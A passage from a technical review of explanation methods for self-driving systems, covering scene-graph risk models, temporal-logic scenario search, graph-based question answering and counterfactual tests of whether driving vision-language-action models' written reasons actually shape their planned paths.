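The drivers in the nuScenes data may all have been human. *GPT-Driver* (2023), which trains a language model to plan paths on nuScenes, treats the recorded paths as human driving. If all the drivers were human, no experiment in this line of work has yet explained a decision made by a self-driving system.

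Such an explanation could mislead. In the Tempe collision, for example, a classifier trained on relation chains might well have identified the woman as the reason the car began to slow, although the car was slowing for a planned right turn.

Related methods share this limit. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) builds a probabilistic model of a vehicle's behaviour from nuScenes trajectories and explains its actions in terms of desires and intentions, such as letting a pedestrian cross. People tend to find such explanations satisfying, but the method infers the intentions from the vehicle's movement.

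*GridDriver* (2026) turns such descriptions into training data for a driving model that also produces text. A program fills in sentence templates from the labelled boxes, the map and the car's own motion, so it can use road information that the QXG lacks. The program's explanations were fully correct in 89.9% of nuScenes frames, and most of the errors were missed road users. Explanations generated by a model were fully correct in 80.0% of the same frames. The driving model's explanations come from inside the car's system, but it learned to produce them from a program that never had access to the reasons for any driving decision.

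## Scene graphs for risk scoring and for answering questions

In the QXG work, researchers build a graph of a drive and then search it for reasons that may be unrelated to the driver's own. Other systems compute their output from a scene graph, so the relations in the graph are among the actual causes of that output. If such a system rates a lane change as dangerous, an engineer knows to look in the graph for the explanation, though it can still be hard to find which relation was responsible for the rating.

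### From camera images to a danger score

Yu, Malawade and colleagues (2020), in *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions*, trained a model to label short videos of lane changes as risky or safe. They were interested in subjective risk, meaning how dangerous a manoeuvre seems to a person. Annotators scored each clip from −2 to 2, and a clip counted as risky if its average was above zero. The same group, as Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *roadscene2vec*, later released an open-source tool that builds such graphs from video or from the CARLA simulator. The model works as follows:

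1. A ready-made detector finds the objects in each camera image.
2. A program converts the image to a view from above and estimates each object's position relative to the ego vehicle.
3. The program builds a graph with nodes for the objects and for three lanes (left, middle and right). Its edges record distance, direction and which lane a vehicle is in.
4. A graph network computes a vector for every node. An attention layer scores the nodes and discards the lowest-scoring ones, and the model adds up the rest to get one vector per image.
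5. A recurrent network processes these vectors in order. A second attention layer weights the images, and a final layer outputs "risky" or "safe".

The distance relations run from "near collision" (within 4 feet, or 1.2 metres) to "visible" (within 25 feet, or 7.6 metres). Direction relations exist only within 16 feet, or 4.9 metres. With these thresholds, a car 12 metres ahead is related to the ego vehicle only through its lane. Users of roadscene2vec can change the thresholds.

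Like the graph network in the 2025 QXG test, this one starts each node's vector from the object's type and updates it through the edges. In each layer, the vector h of node v becomes:

hᵥ′ = Φ₀hᵥ + Σᵣ Φᵣ × (average of hᵤ over all objects u that have relation r to v)

Here Φ₀ and the Φᵣ are learned weights, with a separate Φᵣ for each type of relation. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, every car starts at 1, Φ₀ is 1, and the weights are 0.5 for "near" and 3 for "near collision". An ego vehicle with two cars near it and a third about to hit it gets 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5. If the estimate of the third car's position is off by a metre, the relation might become "super near", and with a weight of 2 for that relation, the result would fall to 3.5. If the detector misses the third car, the result is 1.5, and the output doesn't show that a car is missing.

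The graph therefore determines the score, but roadscene2vec does not track objects from one image to the next. Its recurrent network receives only one combined vector per image, so it can detect that something has come closer but has no relation chain for a particular car.

### Accuracy, history and real video

On 1,043 simulated lane changes, the model was correct 95.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% for a network that uses images in which a detector has coloured the vehicles. When Yu and colleagues built the graphs from the simulator's exact positions instead of from images, accuracy rose only to 96.4%, so errors in the relations lowered accuracy only slightly in simulation. With just 96 clips, the graph model reached 91.8%, while the paper gives the image network's result as 71.2% in one place and 78.2% in another.

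The relations improved the score substantially. A version that used only the types of object present, and averaged over the images, scored 76.2%. Adding the recurrent network raised this to 86.7%, adding the relations instead raised it to 91.0%, and adding both raised it to 94.3%.

Yu and colleagues then took models trained in simulation and tested them on 571 real lane changes filmed by Honda. The graph models averaged 87.8% and the image networks 70.3%. The 87.8% may be less impressive than it looks. The group later labelled a Honda set of the same size and name for collisions and near-collisions. That set had 7.21 safe clips for every dangerous one, so a program that always answered "safe" would also score 87.8% on it. The earlier test used risk labels instead, so its balance of safe and dangerous clips may have been different.

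The later paper, *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021), adapts the model to make a collision prediction after every image. It also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. A model cannot raise this coefficient just by giving the most common answer. The table gives accuracy, with the coefficient in brackets. The last column is calculated from the share of clips without a collision.

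| Clips | Graph model, all earlier images | Graph model, five images | Image network, five images | Always "no collision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,043 simulated | 91.0% (0.54) | 91.4% (0.53) | 88.3% (0.29) | 88.8% |
| 306 simulated, balanced | 83.7% (0.68) | 79.5% (0.58) | 68.5% (0.37) | 50.0% |
| Real dashcam crashes | 70.1% (0.40) | 65.3% (0.31) | 48.9% (−0.04) | 52.1% |

The image network was at a disadvantage because it received grey images of only 64 by 64 pixels, while the graph model relied on a detector working from the original video. The comparison between the two graph models is fairer. On the balanced clips and the dashcam crashes, a longer history of relations improved the predictions by four to five percentage points. However, the longer history was only a whole clip, lasting between one and five seconds. The clips in the largest simulated set average 1.87 seconds, and five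 images cover about a quarter of a second. The result therefore supports using sequences of relations, but does not test them much beyond four seconds.

The dashcam test is also easier than real prediction in one respect, because the model receives images of the crash itself. Each "collision" clip runs from one second before the impact until the collision is over. The test is harder in another respect, because converting the images to a view from above requires lane markings of known size. Malawade and colleagues adjusted the conversion by hand for every clip, but many of the roads were snowy, unpaved or unmarked, which made the distances unreliable.

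Among the models trained in simulation, the graph model had an average correlation of 0.33 on the Honda clips and the image network had 0.06. Graphs seem to transfer to real video better than images do, though 0.33 is far from reliable.

### Node scores as explanations

roadscene2vec can colour each node by its attention score, and its documentation treats a high score as a sign that the object had more impact on the decision. The evidence from Yu and colleagues is one simulated clip of 36 images, in which the ego vehicle changes lanes and hits a yellow car. The scores of both vehicles rise as they approach each other, and the weights on the images peak just before the collision. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model can pinpoint the critical factors behind its assessment.

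The picture is plausible. One reason to take these scores more seriously than Kim and Canny's attention weights, which are never exactly zero, is that this layer removes the lowest-scoring nodes completely. In the best version of the risk model, it removes half of the nodes.

However, the graph network passes information between neighbouring nodes before the layer removes any. A pedestrian's node may change the ego vehicle's vector before the layer removes that node. The pedestrian would then affect the danger score but appear irrelevant in the display. Jain and Wallace suspected the same kind of mixing in their language models.

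It is also doubtful that the model needs the scores. On the 1,043 simulated clips, the collision predictor had a correlation of 0.56 without the attention layer and 0.54 with it. Malawade and colleagues got their best results on the dashcam crashes after removing the layer, so the model that performed best on real collisions produces no node scores.

A researcher could easily apply counterfactual removal here by deleting the yellow car's node, rerunning the model and checking whether "risky" changed to "safe". Deleting a node would not leave a black patch, as masking the car in an image would. Yu and colleagues did not report doing this, so their example shows where the attention went but not what the assessment depended on.

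### Searching recorded driving for a pattern

A graph can also produce an output without any learned scoring. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, search recordings for situations that engineers want to study, such as another car cutting in. They write the situation as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. For a cut-in from the right, they define three conditions on a vehicle e:

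- φ₁: e is in the lane to the right, going the same way as the moving ego vehicle and within a set distance.
- φ₂: e is in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead and to one side.
- φ₃: e is directly ahead in that lane, within a set distance.

The formula is φ₁ ∧ (φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ (φ₂ U (φ₃ ∧ F ¬φ₃)))). In words, φ₁ holds until φ₂ does, φ₂ holds until φ₃ does, and φ₃ eventually stops holding. A program checks the formula against the sequence of graphs and returns the vehicle, the start and the end.

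Ramdhan and colleagues had to add tracking to roadscene2vec because the formula refers to the same vehicle throughout. They also replaced its three fixed lanes with real ones from a map where they could. Its terms need careful reading, since "near" means 18 to 30 metres in the version they describe.

They searched 850 recordings of 15 seconds each from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. The table gives F1 scores, where a match must identify the right vehicle and cover at least half of the event.

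| Situation | Number of events | Camera only | With measured positions and speeds | With map as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle within 30 m | 1,370 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Following a vehicle within 60 m | 1,948 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Cut-in from the right | 64 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Graphs made from camera images alone were close to useless for finding a car that the ego vehicle was following, because they produced a match in over 90% of the recordings that contained no such car. Adding measured tracks and maps improved the results, but the list of correct events came from rules applied to those same tracks and maps. The scores therefore measure agreement with a conventional rule-based search, as Ramdhan and colleagues say, although they also checked a sample of the events by hand.

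The 55 cut-ins that the program found had a median length of eight seconds. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a sequence of relations can describe real driving for longer than four seconds, at least when the positions are accurate. It doesn't include a comparison with heat maps, which nobody would use for this task.

Here the graph and the formula completely determine the output, so an engineer can look up when each condition became true and trace any mistake to a graph, a condition or the formula. But one wrong relation may make the program miss an event. If the tracker gives the car a new identity halfway through the cut-in, neither identity satisfies the whole formula and the program finds nothing. The tracker split 34% of the road users into two or more tracks, and the longest track covered on average only 64% of the time that a road user was in view. In crowded streets,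 the program often found the right moment but identified the wrong vehicle. When Ramdhan and colleagues did not count that mistake, the score for following within 60 metres rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

Some relations are missing from the graph because no detector supplies them. Driving past a stopped school bus is serious for a robotaxi, but roadscene2vec cannot represent the bus's extended stop sign. Ramdhan and colleagues asked a Gemini model about the sign in each image and stored the answer in the graph. This identified all seven recordings with a stopped bus and wrongly flagged seven others. The search that follows is deterministic, but the language model's errors can still make its results wrong.

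### Answering questions from the graph

In DriveLM, the dataset whose annotators marked the relevant objects for the 2025 QXG test, the graph links questions and answers rather than objects. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these links as logical dependencies. For example, an answer about which pedestrian matters might lead to a question about where that pedestrian will go, and then to one about whether the car should brake. The graph organises a line of reasoning, but it contains no distances or directions that a program could check an answer against. If a model builds on its own earlier answers and the first one picks the wrong pedestrian, the later answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong.

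Wang and colleagues' own system answers questions using a graph of objects. Each object has one permanent node and another node for every frame in which it appears. Some edges connect an object's successive per-frame nodes, and others record which of six directions one object lies in from another. For a question such as "How many pedestrians are in front of the bus?", a symbolic program selects the right frame, finds the bus, keeps the pedestrians with the "front" relation to it and counts them. The program gives no answer if it does not support the question or if several answers remain possible. The system uses a language model only in those cases, giving it relevant facts retrieved from the graph and filtered by frame, object type and direction.

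They tested it on 5,916 questions from NuScenes-QA about ten nuScenes scenes. These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model:

| System | Existence | Counting | Type of object | Status | Comparison | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program alone, with extra rules | 76.2 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 65.8 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| Language model alone | 84.3 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 86.3 | 76.2 | 75.2 |
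| Symbolic program first | 88.8 | 75.7 | 69.9 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 80.6 |

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, trying the symbolic program first raised the total score from 71.3% to 77.9%. Comparison questions give a rough measure of the noise, because the language model answers all of them in both set-ups. Scores on these questions still differ by about two percentage points between set-ups, in opposite directions for the two models. The overall gains of five to seven points are clearly larger than this noise.

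Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions went to the language model. These included all 1,034 comparison questions (17% of the total) and an unknown number of others. Running time fell by 30% with GPT and 44% with DeepSeek. If symbolic answers take almost no time and the other questions are about equally slow, roughly a third to a half of the questions were probably answered without the language model. The average answer still took 15 seconds with GPT, not counting the time to build the graph.

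The counting result is surprisingly low. The graphs came from human-checked boxes, and *GRAVA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites NuScenes-QA as an example of generating questions from scene graphs based on existing annotations. A program that counts exactly on a graph much like the one behind the questions might be expected to get nearly all of them right. But the symbolic program may be counting the wrong objects, as Wang and colleagues attribute its errors to varied wording, ambiguous references and questions with several possible objects.

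The graph determines the symbolic program's answer, and an engineer can inspect the objects the program counted. The retrieved facts inform the language model's answer but don't determine it, and the model may misuse them. In both cases, missing information in the graph can produce a definite answer. If no pedestrian matches the description, the symbolic program answers "no", even if the detector missed someone. If a vehicle has no recorded status, the system fills in "stopped". The CAIDLOGIC program handles missing information better because it has a separate value for "no evidence".

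The graph spans about 20 seconds, but every question in the test concerns a single frame. The language model cannot retrieve the edges that link an object's successive states. Nobody has yet tested whether the system could answer a question such as "Was the pedestrian already walking towards the road before the car slowed down?"

### GRAVA: written reasons with locations

GRAVA is a driving VLA that writes its reasons before it outputs a path, and attaches a location to each object it mentions. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, it identifies a vehicle by its bounding-box coordinates in the image and describes it as stopped 15 metres ahead in the same lane. It reasons that the car must slow down for this vehicle and be cautious of another in the lane to the right, so it should keep its lane and decelerate. The model then outputs a manoeuvre type and a few numbers, which a fixed formula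 turns into a four-second path.

The graph behind this text exists only during training. A set of AI tools builds it by locating the objects in a recorded scene, then keeping the objects and interactions that would justify the path the human driver took. Liu and colleagues turn the result into 70,000 written examples. Like the sentences in BDD-X, these are rationalisations of human driving, but they also include positions and speeds. GRAVA has no graph on the road, so no program checks its text against one.

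The locations seem to improve the driving. Liu and colleagues trained versions that write different amounts of text before acting and tested them on their own set of difficult scenes, such as blocked lanes and roadworks. Both scores are out of 100.

| Text before the action | Passing or waiting correctly at key objects | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 74.8 |
| Coarse reasoning | 80.6 | 77.9 |
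| Located objects only | 87.9 | 85.5 |
| Located objects, interactions and decisions | 92.3 | 90.1 |

Describing how the objects affect the car improved results by more than four points over listing the objects alone, which gives some support to relations over lists of weights. The text also influences the path. When Liu and colleagues replaced a poor attempt's reasoning with a better attempt's for the same scene, the average driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the reasoning ends with a decision, such as to decelerate, and the path may follow that decision whatever the text says about the objects. Changing a single distance or box, as researchers have begun to do with other driving VLAs, would show whether the path also depends on the description of the objects.

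The text does not fully determine the path, because the model can also use the image when it chooses an action. It could brake for a pedestrian it never mentioned. In the last stage of training, Liu and colleagues also reward the text and the action together, based only on how well the car drives, so a false reason gets the same reward as a true one if the path is equally good.

Attaching a location to a statement makes it easier to check, but not more likely to be correct. GRAVA scored 5.7 out of 10 on questions that asked for a description of a critical object, the best result of the four models tested and far above the 2.0 of the model it was built from. It also receives only one camera image at a time, along with the car's own state and motion history, so any speed it gives for another vehicle is a guess from indirect cues.

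Even the training examples contain errors. Liu and colleagues publish all 30 questions and answers for one scene at a junction. One answer describes a box as a vehicle in the lane to the left, while another describes the same box as a pedestrian near the crossing, 21.9 metres away and moving at walking speed.

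## Removing objects and editing reasons: tests on Alpamayo and similar models

A driving VLA's written reason for braking can cite a pedestrian who had no effect on its path. Researchers can test this by changing the image or the written reason and running the model again. In 2026, two groups did so with Alpamayo, a family of open driving VLAs from NVIDIA. At launch, NVIDIA (2026) described Alpamayo's written reasons as "showing the logic behind each decision". NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview updated in August 2026, adds that these reasons make driving decisions auditable for safety validation.

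### One sentence of causes, then a path

According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), the version released in March receives four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, and 16 recent positions of the car, covering 1.6 seconds. A vision-language model first writes a "chain of causation", usually one sentence, for example that the car should nudge right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. A second network, the action expert, then produces a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds. It refines random noise step by step into accelerations and curves, so different random seeds can give different paths for the same scene.

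According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert attends to everything the first network has stored, including the images, the car's past motion and the text. It therefore does not have to rely on the sentence.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model now called Alpamayo 1, describes how the training sentences were produced. Annotators watched the two seconds before a driving decision and listed what might have influenced it. They then watched the next six seconds, identified the decision, and wrote a reason using only the items on their list. Language models labelled most of the data in a similar way. This keeps later events out of the reasons, but the reasons still come from observers, as they do in BDD-X. The observers had two seconds of video, so a model that receives 0.4 seconds of images may learn to write about movements it cannot detect.

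NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve the sentences and their agreement with the path. In a small version of the model, rewarding only the quality of the reasoning raised the reasoning score from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5 but lowered the share of sentences that matched the path from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for matching raised that share to 0.85.

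A program measures the match by comparing the manoeuvre in the sentence with the one in the path. If the sentence is "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows down along the path, they match, even if the model slowed for the car in front.

### Erasing objects from one image

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested which objects affect Alpamayo 1's path. For each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they used the front-camera image with the most detected objects. An image-editing model erased one object at a time and filled the gap with realistic background, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. This avoids the black patches left by Kim and Canny's masking test.

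For each image, Alpamayo 1 generated K paths, which Panda and colleagues averaged into one mean path p̄ with T points. They measured an object's influence by the average distance (AD) between the mean paths with and without it, and by the distance between the two endpoints (FD):

AD = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

FD = ‖p̄_T(edited) − p̄_T(original)‖

Suppose the original mean path has points 5, 10 and 15 metres ahead, and erasing a pedestrian moves them to 6, 12 and 18 metres. The points shift by 1, 2 and 3 metres, so AD is 2 metres and FD is 3 metres.

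The table gives the results for the larger or more surprising classes. Across all classes, 210 of the 3,062 objects came first in their scene, an average rate of 6.9%.

| Class | Number of objects | Average AD | Share ranked first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 7.7% |
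| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 7.9% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 5.0% |

Traffic lights had more effect than cars on average, although they take up far less of the image. Erasing a red light moved the path by an average of 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. Red lights should matter more in this test, because a car waiting at a red light might drive off if the light disappeared, while a car passing a green light has no reason to change its plan. However, Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

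Other results are harder to defend. On average, a fire hydrant mattered more than a person, though there were only 17 hydrants. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

### Influence, noise and the effect of editing

Panda and colleagues ran the whole test three times with different random seeds. Only 5.7% of objects kept their rank in all three runs, and 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. Random rankings would give lower figures, about 0.4% and 4% in a scene with 15 objects, which is about average. But an engineer who ran the test once and reported the three most important objects would probably have to replace at least one of them after a second run.

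Panda and colleagues suggest that this instability arises because the model rarely relies on one object and draws on several cues together. Alternatively, the ranking may have changed because the sampled paths did. Suppose the endpoints of Alpamayo's paths for a single image vary with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The difference between the means of two independent sets of K paths then has a standard deviation of √(2/K) metres, which is 1.4 metres for one path, 0.58 for six and 0.14 for a hundred. By comparison, the average FD after erasing a car was 0.98 metres. Panda and colleagues do not give K, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that the model generates one path by default.

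Averaging over hundreds of objects does not remove this noise, because distances are never negative and so random shifts to the left and right do not cancel out. Objects with no influence would still have a positive average AD.

Two controls would help. Running the unedited image again with a different seed would measure how far the path moves when nothing in the scene has changed. Erasing and refilling an empty patch of road or wall the same size as the removed object would also measure the effect of editing. Panda and colleagues report neither control, whereas Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's removal test of PlanT 2.0 at least had a threshold that allowed for noise. The empty-patch control is particularly important because large objects had more influence. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average, and the second-ranked ones 13,932. Erasing a bus may move the path because the bus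 was close and in the way, or because the edit replaced so much of the image.

Some of Panda and colleagues' other findings are also what noise would produce. Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the recorded one in 49.3% of cases. Chance would give 50%, but they interpret the result as a sign that the model considers the scene as a whole. In a typical scene, the top object's AD was 2.35 standard deviations above the scene's average. Some object always has the highest AD, and the largest of 15 random numbers from a skewed distribution, such as the exponential, would be about as far above the average, but they interpret the gap as disproportionate influence.

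The objects may still have had an influence. The difference between red and green lights is large, and editing alone is unlikely to have caused it, since both kinds of light are small. But paths may vary more at red lights anyway, because the car waits in some samples and sets off in others. Rerunning the model on the unedited images would also show whether they do.

### A still image and blank cameras

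Panda and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1 a single still image and set the input from the other cameras to zero. This isolates the effect of one edit, because an object erased from the front view cannot remain visible in another. But a single image is far from the model's normal input. NVIDIA warns that Alpamayo 1.5 is "primarily trained and only tested" with its default cameras and frames, which are the same as Alpamayo 1's. Without side views, a model may rely more on what is in front or produce more erratic paths.

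A still image shows no movement, as in BDD-OIA, while the position history indicates that the ego vehicle is moving. This may partly explain why the pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above the one stepping out. Four real frames would have given the model at least some evidence of who was moving and in which direction.

Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity before and after each edit, focusing on the last position in the text sequence, where the first network hands over to the action expert. About 17% of the erased objects were "silent", meaning that erasing them changed the activity there by less than the median but changed the accuracy of the path by more than the median. This figure does not estimate how often objects bypass the handover, because medians define the groups. Silent objects are unsurprising, since the action expert can attend directly to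 the stored image features.

### PixelSHAP: masking objects in combination

Even without noise, erasing one object at a time can miss redundant causes, as it could with PlanT 2.0. Panda and colleagues mention scenes where a person on the crossing and two red lights each give the car a reason to stop.

Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, masks objects in different combinations. PixelSHAP finds the objects in an image, hides some of them, and measures how similar the model's new answer is to its original one. It then calculates a Shapley value for each object, the same kind of average that *Play Fair* uses for video frames:

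φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of objects, S is any set of objects that leaves out object i, and v(S) is the similarity of the answers when only the objects in S are visible. Suppose two red lights are the only objects, and v is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 if neither is. Whichever light is added first raises v from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each light gets a value of 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. Erasing each light on its own would give both a score of 0.

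Exact Shapley values would take too many runs, so PixelSHAP masks each object on its own and then samples some combinations. Goldshmidt cites earlier work on text, in which scores from masking one item at a time had a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. The correlation could be much lower in a scene with two redundant red lights, where the one-at-a-time scores are wrong for the objects that matter.

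The shape of the mask also matters. If the mask follows an object's outline, the model may recognise the silhouette. A rectangle hides the silhouette but may also cover part of a neighbouring object. As a compromise, Goldshmidt uses a rectangle but leaves the neighbours' pixels visible. In a test where GPT-4o answered questions about photographs, PixelSHAP ranked the object needed for the answer first in 60.6% of cases with this mask, 57.6% with the outline and 53.2% with the full rectangle. Choosing the object nearest the centre was right 37.5% of the time.

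GPT-4o itself wrote the questions and chose the correct objects, so the test measures whether PixelSHAP finds the object a sensible model would use. The full-rectangle mask changed the answers most but gave the worst rankings, so a large change can come from the mask instead of the object.

PixelSHAP scores changes in text, so if a driving model still wrote "slowing for the pedestrian" but slowed down much later, the score would not change. Applying the formula to paths would only require a different value function v, such as the distance from the original path, but it would also multiply the number of runs, each with its own sampling noise.

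### Editing the written reasons

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) changed the text but not the images. It tested four driving VLAs: Alpamayo 1, Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes for short movements, which make up the path. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its path planner receives an internal summary instead of the text of the answers.

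Manalu and colleagues let each model write its reasons, replaced them with an edited version, and had the model produce a new path. They tried five edits:

- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swapping in a decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for instance from "nudge right" to "nudge left"
- negating the decision with a template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became driving on because the way was clear

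A model may react to new wording even if the meaning is the same. They therefore also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. The object-removal test lacks a control like the paraphrase. Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras to get a scale for each model. The table gives average shifts along the path in metres. PhysicalAI-AV is NVIDIA's own driving dataset.

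| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

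Removing their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. AutoVLA seems to need some text in the usual place, but what the text says about driving affects the path much less.

Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, as all three edits that changed the decision moved its path by about half a metre or more. Deleting the sentence, however, had practically no more effect than paraphrasing it. The action expert can apparently plan the path from the images and the car's past motion without a true sentence, but a false one can still change the path. An engineer could therefore wrongly conclude that the sentence has no influence after testing only deletion, or that the path depends on it after testing only reversal.

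Rewriting the decision had the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5, at 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues take this as evidence of weak coupling, but the percentage is hard to interpret. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, while nudging left and nudging right may differ by only a metre or two, so even a path that followed the edited sentence perfectly might have a low percentage. The measure is also a distance, so it does not show whether the path moved in the direction of the new decision.

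Strong coupling between the written reason and the car's driving would not always be desirable. If somebody changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the way is clear", a safe car should still stop because the pedestrian is still in the images, but that would also mean the sentence did not cause the stop.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently to the meaning of the text than Alpamayo 1. Manalu and colleagues write that the two models differ only in their final training, since only Alpamayo 1.5 had reinforcement learning. That would suggest that rewarding a match between text and path strengthens the text's influence. But NVIDIA's descriptions list other differences, including a newer language backbone and the ability to take navigation instructions.

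### Saying left and going right

In a simpler test, Manalu and colleagues took the scenes where a model wrote that it would move left or right and checked which side its path ended on. They did not remove any objects or edit the model's reasons.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
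| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

For the Alpamayo models, whose selling point is that they explain their decisions, the stated direction was no better than chance. But the test may be unfair to them. Many of their sentences are about nudges, which NVIDIA defines as brief movements around an obstacle. After 6.4 seconds, the car may have passed the obstacle and returned to its original position in the lane, so the endpoint would not show that it had moved. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right would still end up to the left of where it started. By contrast, AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, which is more like the difference between two turns. It would be fairer to measure the car's greatest sideways movement relative to its lane.

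AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation, because changing the meaning of its text had little effect on its path, even though the two nearly always matched. They can match without the text influencing the path if both follow from the same input, such as the driving instruction AutoVLA receives. If that instruction is to turn left, the model can write "turn left" and turn left without using its own text.

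### Removing the objects that a model names

Manalu and colleagues also ran the test that Foutter and colleagues proposed with the fallen tree. They erased the object each model gave as its reason from every frame and camera view where it appeared, then had the model write a new reason and path. There were 157 such objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Their editing method also removed shadows and reflections, and they discarded edits that left traces of the object, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

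The new reasons never described the erased object as still present. So the text depends on the images, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text first described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, the text described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the model's path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened or the average shift in the path, so their evidence on removal is weaker than their evidence on edited text.

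Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found a similar gap between models' answers and their driving. They asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red, and compared the models' paths under such changes with constructed reference paths. The models that answered more questions correctly did not produce more accurate paths. But the changes were made only in the wording of the questions, so a model that kept to its original path may have been relying on images that still showed a green light.

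### Explanations that name one object

A heat map can be hottest over a pedestrian, an attention list can rank the pedestrian first, and a graph method can select the pedestrian's relation chain. These methods all single out the pedestrian, and the removal experiments raise problems for each of them.

With Alpamayo, the pedestrian may matter most under one random seed but not under another. To explain a particular stop, an investigator would need the seed and the exact inputs from that moment, or would have to run the model many times and report how often the pedestrian mattered most. Unlike the disagreement among graph models, which came from training separate models, this instability occurs within a single trained model.

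An explanation that names only one object can also be wrong, because several objects, such as two red lights and a pedestrian, may each have been reason enough for the car to stop. A softmax hides this by dividing attention among them, and a graph method that picks the highest-scoring pair does so by dropping the others. A useful report would list the objects whose removal moved the path by clearly more than an empty edit did, and then test them together.

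Removing an object also shows only whether it affected the car at the time. Chembu and colleagues distinguish active objects, whose absence would change the car's behaviour, from dormant ones, which don't affect it yet but could soon, such as a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing. Erasing the waiting pedestrian may correctly leave the path unchanged, but a safety engineer would still want to know whether the model would react if the pedestrian stepped out. To test that, the engineer would have to move the pedestrian into the road.

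### Testing longer sequences

Panda and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether an object's earlier movement mattered, because the model received none of it. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from every frame the model used, but Alpamayo uses only four. Between the first and last, a pedestrian covers only about 40 centimetres of the eleven-metre walk towards the road. The newest version, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), uses six cameras in its standard set-up but still only four frames from each.

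The tests therefore miss how earlier events changed the car's position. If the pedestrian made the car slow slightly at the start of the walk, the car would be further back when the pedestrian reached the kerb. Erasing the pedestrian from only the last four frames would leave that earlier slowing in place, so the test would underestimate the pedestrian's effect.

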